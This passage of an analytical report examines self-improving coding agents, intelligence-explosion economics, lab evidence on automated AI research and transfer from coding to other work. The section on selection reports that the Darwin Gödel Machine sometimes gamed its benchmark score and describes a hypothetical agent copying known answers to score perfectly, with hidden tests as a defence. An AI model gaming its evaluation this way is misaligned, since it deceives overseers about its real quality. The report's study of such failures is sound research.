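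According to the same paper, a single unchanging program could reproduce an entire run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits included, if it had access to the same model and test results. In principle, then, a system that rewrites its own code can solve only problems that some fixed program with those resources could also solve. Rewriting can still make the system much faster or more reliable, which is what an employer would care about.

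### Why a loop around a frozen model should level off

A frozen model limits the loop in two ways. Even the best scaffold can get only so much out of the model with a given amount of computing. The model also proposes and writes the edits, so the loop will find only improvements that the model can generate and implement.

Suppose a model can find 20 useful edits, and each round produces one of them at random, with all 20 equally likely. The first 20 rounds would find about 13 different edits. The next 20 would find about five more, and the 20 after that fewer than two, because most rounds would repeat an edit the system already has. In practice, one edit can make others possible, as the more precise editing command seems to have done, so performance may rise in several steps before it levels off.

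Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they all level off eventually, and a plateau is more informative when it comes well below that limit. SOAR is the clearest example. With its 7-billion-parameter model frozen, the score almost stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, when the model had solved only about 14% of the puzzles. Retraining the model raised the score at every number of attempts, but the score still levelled off, at a higher value. The gains from retraining also shrank with each round. Pourcel and colleagues think one cause may be that the model's programs became too similar, and they don't know whether the limit is fundamental.

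Self-improvement also does not explain all of SOAR's gains. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 19.9% when it learned only from the early attempts of models its own size. It reached 33% after training on attempts from every round and all five models, the largest of which had 123 billion parameters. Two more rounds of practice on the test puzzles, without their answers, raised it to 36%. A large part of the rise therefore depended on extra rounds, help from bigger models, or both.

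The Self-Improving Coding Agent's published scores also seem to be levelling off. Its running best score on SWE-bench rose by 21 points in the first four rounds, nine in the next five and six in the five after that. But the scores are noisy. With 50 tasks, the standard error can reach seven points, and the thirteenth version scored only 27%, although the versions on either side of it scored 44% and 53%.

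The Darwin Gödel Machine is a weaker test. Its gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the edits, while the full system improved for longer. Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether it would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds. The comparison between the Huxley and Mendel versions used a single budget, so it can't show what a larger one would have achieved.

### How selection rewards gaming the score

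A benchmark score reflects both how good an agent is and how much the benchmark misjudges it. We can write this as S = Q + E, where Q is the agent's real quality and E is the error in its score. Selecting the highest S favours agents with a high Q, but it also favours agents with a high E. If Q and E vary independently and follow bell curves, the expected share of the winner's advantage that is real is

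var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

where var means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the agents' real quality has a standard deviation of two points and the error has one of four. Then only 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, of the winner's lead is real.

Some of the error is luck, which repeating the test removes. Errors that come from the agent's code are more harmful because later versions inherit them. Suppose the accounts-payable clerk's firm runs a self-improvement loop on its program writer and scores each version by how often its invoice programs agree with last year's decisions. One edit makes the program writer find those decisions in the firm's files and copy them into its programs. That version gets a perfect score and becomes a likely parent for later versions, although its programs are useless on next year's invoices. This can happen without anything in the system aiming to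 cheat, because copied decisions score as well as correct decisions that a program works out itself.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the company that co-developed the system, reports that it sometimes gamed its score.

One defence is to score changes on tests that the system never sees. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. This defence weakens if thousands of rewrites compete on the same hidden tests, because the loop starts to favour those that happen to benefit from the tests' mistakes. The firm would then need fresh invoices that somebody had decided correctly, and the clerk would probably have to make those decisions.

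### How much came from the loop and how much from better models

The same paper lists SWE-bench scores of 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for the Huxley version and 78.3% for the Mendel version. The three results used different models, so the rising scores don't necessarily show progress in designing loops. The Mendel version's starting agent solved 68.3% of its tasks before the loop had changed anything, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent solved after 80 rounds. The Mendel version started 48 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its loop added 10.

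That comparison is rough. The starting agents differ, the sets of tasks are not identical, and newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. A cleaner comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the original agent and the best one that the loop had found:

| Benchmark | Original agent, model used in the run | Evolved agent, model used in the run | Original agent, Claude 3.7 | Evolved agent, Claude 3.7 |
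|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer model did no better than the old one in the original agent, and nearly all of the improvement depended on the evolved code. On Polyglot, switching models in the original agent added 21 points, and the evolved code then added only one more. The contributions of the model and the code therefore vary, since a crude scaffold can hold back a strong model on one benchmark while a better scaffold adds almost nothing on another.

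A scaffold can still help a more recent model. Liu and colleagues' loop developed an agent for Qwen on SWE-bench. When they ran that agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead, it solved 75% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the starting agent with the same model. But a stronger model without a loop can also outperform a weaker model with one. In SOAR's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38% of the ARC puzzles with one attempt at each, slightly more than SOAR's smallest model solved after all its retraining with 6,000 attempts per puzzle.

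Stronger models therefore probably account for most of the progress in coding agents between 2024 and 2026. Self-improvement loops have still added between 10 and about 40 percentage points on particular benchmarks. Some of those gains came from adding basic features that the starting agents lacked. For example, the original Darwin Gödel Machine agent was deliberately simple, and human engineers had already built better editing tools.

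This is still useful evidence that program-writing systems can make themselves better or cheaper. For $22,000, a loop did scaffold work that would otherwise have needed skilled engineers. But if the benefits run out whenever the model stays the same, each new round of improvement depends on somebody training a better model. SOAR does this training on a small scale for one kind of puzzle, and AI laboratories are trying to do it on a much larger one by automating parts of their own research.

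## Whether the gains compound, and whether general systems arrive first

When a laboratory uses its models to help train better ones, progress can continue past the point where a frozen model would run out of improvements. Better models do research faster, but each advance leaves fewer easy ideas to find, and progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

### Doublings that come sooner or later

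Economists often sum up the balance in a single number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), "software" includes training algorithms, enhancements made to a model after training, and better ways to use computing power when the model runs.

Suppose r is 1.4 and the software does all the research on a fixed number of chips. For quality to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64, so each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before. But the software doing the work is now twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 1.64/2, or 0.82, times as long. In general, each doubling takes

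2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, the figure is 1.35, and progress slows down. Starting from a first doubling of six months, the times in months are:

| Doubling | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.7 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Total | 21 | 30 | 59 |

With r at 1.4, the doubling times add up to no more than about 33 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula implies infinite quality in under three years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that probably no one in the field expects this to happen. The formula can still describe the early part of a process that later reaches a limit.

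Estimates of r are close to the dividing line and very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. In one estimate the paper uses, efficiency triples every year. Research staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth at the largest scale. If effort still triples each year, r is about 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and about 2.1 when it grows tenfold.

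Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from their economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas get harder to find even when r is 1.4, with each doubling taking 64% more work than the last.

For self-improving program synthesis to automate most labour, the cost of each new task program must keep falling until programs can do most paid work more cheaply than people. This could happen even if successive doublings of software quality don't get shorter. If the cost halves whenever software quality doubles, it would fall tenfold in about 16 months with r at 1.4, and in about 29 months with r at 0.7. The difference is larger for a hundredfold fall, which would take two years in the first case and nine in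 the second.

Costs could also fall tenfold without self-improvement. This would take about 25 months if people did all the research and growing budgets kept tripling algorithmic efficiency every year. All these figures are optimistic, because better software doesn't by itself lower the cost of each hour people spend specifying and checking the work.

### What the model leaves out

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often focus on hardware. Their strongest point is that AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and these experiments need chips as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

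Suppose a project takes five weeks of thinking and coding and five weeks of experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding instantly, research goes twice as fast, and even better AI can't speed it up further unless it finds a way to learn more from each experiment. Nobody knows how far better judgment can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this from company data as inconclusive. More chips would also allow more experiments. The number of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year worldwide, and better AI brings in revenue that can buy more.

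The gains will also be limited if AI speeds up only some parts of training. If two steps use equal amounts of computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total falls only by about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Drexler similarly writes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that breaking all the bottlenecks would be revolutionary, but relaxing just one brings only incremental change.

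Past algorithmic progress may also have relied on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, automated researchers could discover algorithms that a laboratory doesn't yet have enough chips to benefit from.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds to the formula the time each round of the loop takes. A new model can't help with research until its developers have trained and tested it. Without this delay, the formula lets doubling times shrink to days and then seconds. If training and testing take at least three months, there can be at most four rounds a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last, but it couldn't become infinite by any fixed date.

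The same paper points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, not intelligence. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they are no cleverer than before. Efficiency helps the labour claim because programs then take less compute to write, but it doesn't help with a program that the system couldn't write with any amount of compute.

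### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about automated research comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in the same data, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

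That finding soon looked out of date. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report on 5 November. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

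Unreleased models explain part of the change from September. Anthropic's documentation for two recent models had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, then at about 1.7 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change in pace.

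METR's report is the best outside evidence so far, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

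The measure may also exaggerate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and not to "messy" ones. This is a serious limitation for the labour claim, because a large part of most jobs is messy.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments. METR's interviewees said that research still advances mainly through AI assistance rather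 than fully autonomous work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, such a system still needs a lot of supervision. Naam reports that OpenAI's models finished only 86% of tasks without help when the tasks would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year.

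Benchmarks suggest that some parts of AI research are much easier to automate than others. In *Import AI 455*, Clark describes a test in which a model has to make a small training program run faster. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average in April 2026. But when agents had to train a small language model to do better on a set of benchmarks, the best agent-trained versions scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

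Open-ended research seems harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that software does all the research, and instead estimate how much more research gets done as models improve. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without any growth in staff or chips, if

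r × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They take r as 1 and estimate the last term from Epoch's index, where a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if a one-point rise on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, makes research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the loop roughly 0.6 times as strong as it would need to be. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If these figures are more accurate, the loop would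 need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

Naam similarly thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argued in September that there was no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up, but METR's report has since weakened that claim. The rest of his argument is largely unaffected, because progress can speed up without the loop sustaining itself.

We can see this by following one improvement around the loop. If the loop's strength is G, one unit of progress makes possible a further G units, then G², and so on. As long as G is less than 1, these add up to

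1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress and holds it there, provided that staff and chips keep growing as before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would correspond to strengths between about 0.2 and 0.7, which are too weak for a runaway. This calculation assumes that the pace has settled, but the pace may still be rising. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger as models improve. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

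Present evidence suggests that self-improvement speeds up progress in program-writing systems but does not yet sustain its own acceleration. That would be enough for this part of the labour claim if the improvements also make programs for tasks outside coding cheaper.

### How soon general systems might follow

A fast loop could also make the claim false. If self-improving program writers soon lead to general systems, some system would pass the test for general intelligence before task programs could do half of all paid work. The forecasters who expect the fastest automation are therefore mostly predicting that the claim will fail.

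The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, separates two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over all parts of AI research but may be narrow elsewhere. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes the group's November update and agrees with its reasoning that the first system would quickly build the second.

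| Forecaster | What arrives | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
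| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, the median year is 2050 |
| Narayanan, July 2026 | AI with a human-like range of abilities | No date, but "a very long way to go" |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects rapid change. In a September essay he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He and Clark both work for Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe its models are about to become far more capable, though a call to slow down doesn't obviously serve that interest.

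Differing definitions don't explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since the AI Futures Project's second milestone and the Forecasting Research Institute's both require AI to outdo skilled professionals across nearly all desk work. Both set a higher standard than general intelligence as defined here, which requires only that one system learn most jobs about as well as people do. A system could reach that level well before either milestone, so program synthesis probably has less time than these dates suggest to automate most labour first.

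*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reports an older forecast by Tom Davidson of the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. At the median, there would be little time between AI that can do half of the tasks and AI that can do them all.

Neither group's dates are very stable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. His date moved largely because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move back. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel before that report came out, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

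### What divides the two views

The two groups disagree about how much AI research resembles the tasks that AI already does well. Clark thinks most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he argues that it may not need to, although progress would be slower without them. In a related argument quoted by Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went within a few years from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem, largely through persistence.

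Those who expect a longer wait think that scores can't guide the most important part of the work. Creativity has no clear test, and Narayanan points out that people also come to understand a problem better while they work on it and can return the next day better at solving it. He says today's systems can't do this. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI research agents will speed up measurable progress without finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new settings. This report uses "general intelligence" mostly to mean that kind of learning.

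Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common assumption that general superintelligence follows soon after automated AI research. He observes that the industry has moved from seeking general intelligence to a narrower pursuit of coding and AI research. If the assumption is wrong, program-writing systems could become extremely good at coding and optimisation while remaining poor at learning an unfamiliar job.

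The labour claim requires program-writing systems to improve quickly at producing useful task programs while remaining slow to learn new work by themselves. Most forecasters in either group don't expect that combination. A long wait for general systems wouldn't be enough to make the claim true, and Narayanan, for example, also expects economic change to be slow.

Over the next year or two, the length of research task that AI can finish without help should show which group's forecast is closer. If general systems are near, OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes should soon rise to days, and AI at Anthropic should begin to complete whole research projects by itself. If benchmark scores keep climbing while these figures barely move, the longer forecasts will look more plausible. Evidence on whether the acceleration METR found extends to messy tasks would also help, since its index can't show this.

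The most direct evidence would come from giving each new program writer the test for general intelligence. If scores on that test rose as quickly as coding scores, the period without general intelligence would probably be short. If coding improved tenfold but the program writer still needed analysts to explain how an accounts office works, task programs would have more time to spread before a general system arrived.

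## Whether skill at coding carries over to other work

If a year of self-improvement makes a program writer far better at fixing software bugs, the accounts-payable clerk's firm could benefit in three ways. A short script can do some of the clerk's tasks, such as reconciling a supplier's statement. Practice at coding may also have given the underlying model habits that help with other work, such as checking a result before handing it over. Or the system may have become better at improving programs of every kind, so that it needs fewer attempts to build a good fraud detector.

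Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a model can be very good at writing spreadsheet scripts without having learned anything that helps it settle a dispute.

### Measuring transfer

A simple measure of transfer is

T = gain on held-out tasks / gain on trained tasks

with both gains in percentage points. If training raises a coding score from 40% to 60% and an office-work score from 30% to 35%, T is 5/20, or 0.25. If the office score falls to 26% instead, T is −0.2.

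A low T limits how much coding progress can raise scores on other work, because coding scores can't exceed 100%. If T is 0.25, raising the coding score from 60% to 100% would raise the office work score by only 10 points, from 35% to 45%.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes held-out tasks in a familiar environment from held-out environments, which the system has never seen. An invoice from a new supplier is a new task in a familiar environment, while a customs dispute may be a new environment. The claim that self-improving program synthesis could automate most labour depends on gains in new environments.

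The ratio also misleads when the gain on trained tasks is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on mathematics using a similar index, based on relative gains. One model improved only modestly at mathematics, and its index for other kinds of reasoning was 741%, which would suggest that the training helped other reasoning seven times as much as mathematics. But nearly all the gain outside mathematics came from one planning benchmark, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, and the model got worse at coding.

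### Office work that a script can do

An agent asked to reconcile a supplier's statement can load the statement and the ledger, match the lines and print the differences. This takes the same skills as any small programming job, so the agent doesn't have to transfer its coding skill to a different kind of work.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks of digital work outside software. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, which could search the web and run code, matched or beat the professional's work in 74% of comparisons. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law. One of its tasks is to value what shareholders would receive if a company became a property trust, using a folder that also contains files about unrelated companies.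 The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of freelance multimedia projects, no model reached 5%.

Part of the spread comes from the tools. In one of the Remote Labor Index setups, agents worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they used weaker substitutes. In APEX-Agents, agents had 79 tools, many of which only wrap standard Python libraries for editing Word and PowerPoint files. Brand and Burnham suspect that agents would score higher if they wrote code instead, because models are probably better at using those libraries than the wrappers, but they did not test this.

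These scores show that models with code tools can do a good deal of office work, but skill at coding may not be the reason, since the same models were also trained on text about accounting and law. A cleaner experiment would be to train a model further on coding alone and then test whether its office work improves.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work for the training-data supplier Surge AI, did the training half of that experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks, some in software projects and some at a command line. The reward was the share of checks on the requested work that the agent passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before.

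Partial credit matters because a model learns by comparing its attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time, and a pass-or-fail score then gives it nothing to learn from.

The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks come from seven fields including science, hardware and media, it went from 1.4% to 12.1%. On a set of 20 very large software projects, it went from one success to five. But the agents did all of this work by writing code or typing commands, and Mehta and colleagues didn't test any other kind of work.

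They also examined what the training had changed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new software features, the original model's failed attempts passed a median of 86% of the required tests. In the cases they read, the trained model more often implemented every requirement, tested its work against the request and kept track of what it must not break. They conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that training taught it to finish the work. If so, the training should also help outside coding, since clerical work also requires finishing tasks.

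### What training on mathematics and code does elsewhere

Most direct tests of this kind use short problems and small models, and their results conflict.

Huan and colleagues trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. One learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. Both became much better at mathematics. The reinforcement version also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on a group of tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The imitation version fell to 21.1% on that group.

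*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less carryover. It compared 18 models before and after reinforcement training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained in and fell by 3.19 points in others. One coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with legal, financial or medical questions.

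The different starting points may explain much of this disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a raw model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It scored 10% on questions about a short passage, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Any training that rewards proper answers might fix that. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that already answered properly, so those models could not improve in this way. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because it found that reinforcement learning mainly restored abilities that earlier imitation training had damaged.

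Smaller experiments show that the result depends heavily on which skill is trained and which is tested. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised a model's algebra score by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), training on a small set of coding problems cut a model's mathematics score by 13.8%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that code training improved most other test scores for a model already trained to follow instructions. In a model without that earlier training, it sometimes made the answers so rigid that the grader couldn't extract them.

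*Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual puzzles, suggests that the losses occur because training can teach a default strategy that suits one kind of task and is wrong for another. A model trained on geometry probably learned to read the picture and answer at once, and it then did slightly worse on puzzles that require working through each step. A system that writes invoice programs could fail in the same way if it learned from coding that every request has one correct answer, since in a dispute the firm often has to choose between two acceptable outcomes.

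The direction of transfer matters most for labour, because the claim needs gains to carry over from checkable work such as coding to work that nobody can check automatically. Hu and colleagues found that training on law, finance and medicine helped with mathematics and code, but training on mathematics and code mostly failed to help with the other three. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model that predicts human preferences, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when the reward came from an automatic verifier, open-ended answers stopped improving early, whatever the requests were. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the best source of transfer among the four fields it tested. If the asymmetry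 is real, it counts against the labour claim.

### Training on office work

The clearest result for long tasks is of transfer from office work to coding. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), also at Surge AI, trained an open model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its score on unseen office tasks rose from 10% to 27.5%, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. SWE-Bench Pro has known faults, but they affected the model's scores both before and after training.

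On coding tasks, the trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38% before training, and added about a quarter as many lines. Ritchie and colleagues describe similar changes in office work. One task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to the shop. The original model divided the two numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange and carried on. The trained model identified what the columns meant and divided them correctly.

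The study covers one model and one training run. The model began by imitating 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have learned some of its better habits from those attempts rather than from office work.

Putting these results on the same scale gives:

| Training | Held-out tasks | Gain on trained kind | Gain elsewhere | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, by reinforcement (Huan and colleagues) | Coding | 26.1 | 10.9 | 0.42 |
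| Mathematics, by reinforcement (Huan and colleagues) | Tests needing little reasoning | 26.1 | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics, by imitation (Huan and colleagues) | Tests needing little reasoning | 22.1 | −24.6 | −1.1 |
| Various, 18 models (Hu and colleagues) | Other fields | 2.9 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Office work (Ritchie and colleagues) | Other work with office tools | 17.5 | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| Office work (Ritchie and colleagues) | Software engineering | 17.5 | 5.8 | 0.33 |

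The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so small differences in T mean little. No row measures the effect of long coding tasks on office work, which matters most for the labour claim.

Two other studies suggest that transfer depends on how similar the interactions are. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that practice with varied software tools raised scores on two other tool-using benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while mathematics, science and coding scores held steady or rose a little. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model that practised haggling in one simulated market improved from 0.174 to 0.491 in another. A copy that practised arranging calendar meetings got worse at haggling, falling from 0.318 to 0.167, even though both tasks involve reaching an agreement with somebody.

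### Hyperagents: carrying over the method of improvement

A system that writes programs might also learn how to improve them, and apply that skill in a new field. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not show this, because both its test tasks and its edits to itself involved coding. An agent that solved more test tasks was therefore likely to be better at editing its own code. If the loop had scored agents on poetry, it would have favoured agents that wrote better poems, and these might have been no better at editing code.

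*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the system to remove this dependence. Each "hyperagent" is one program with two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a foundation model. The meta agent can see earlier versions' results, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are much the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

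The researchers used four fields:

- **Coding.** The agent solves programming exercises from Polyglot.
- **Paper review.** It reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards.** It writes the scoring code that trains a simulated four-legged robot. Practice tasks asked for a robot that walks forward, and the final test asked for one that raises its body as high as possible.
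- **Olympiad grading.** It grades solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers compare its grades with experts' grades. They reserved this field for testing transfer.

On coding, the system rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. For paper review and robot rewards, they ran each version of the system five times for 100 rounds and report the median score on held-out tests:

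| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each field | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.63 | 0.35 |

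The hyperagents clearly beat the versions with parts removed, but their lead over the hand-adapted machine could be due to chance. Even so, they didn't need the hand adaptation, which a firm would otherwise pay an engineer to do for each new field.

The zeros in the paper-review column make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. The accuracy figures in the system's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half the papers in its practice set. If the test set was similar, random guessing would score about 0.5, so 0.71 is a modest result.

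To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and set them to build a grader for Olympiad solutions. They froze the meta agent, gave it 50 attempts, and measured how much the best resulting grader improved on the starting one. Then they repeated the test with only one part of the hyperagent transferred:

| Part transferred | Median gain | Range over five runs |
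|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the part of the system that makes improvements. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. The meta agents had added tools that would help in almost any field, such as a record of each version's scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. According to one note, an earlier correction had gone too far and made the reviewer accept 94% of papers.

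This is the best evidence so far that a method of improvement can carry over, but the starting grader had also scored zero because of its format. Fixing the format may have produced much of the 0.62 in one step. The transferred meta agents were evidently much better at finding out why a program was failing, which is a valuable skill, but the test doesn't show how much they improved the grading itself.

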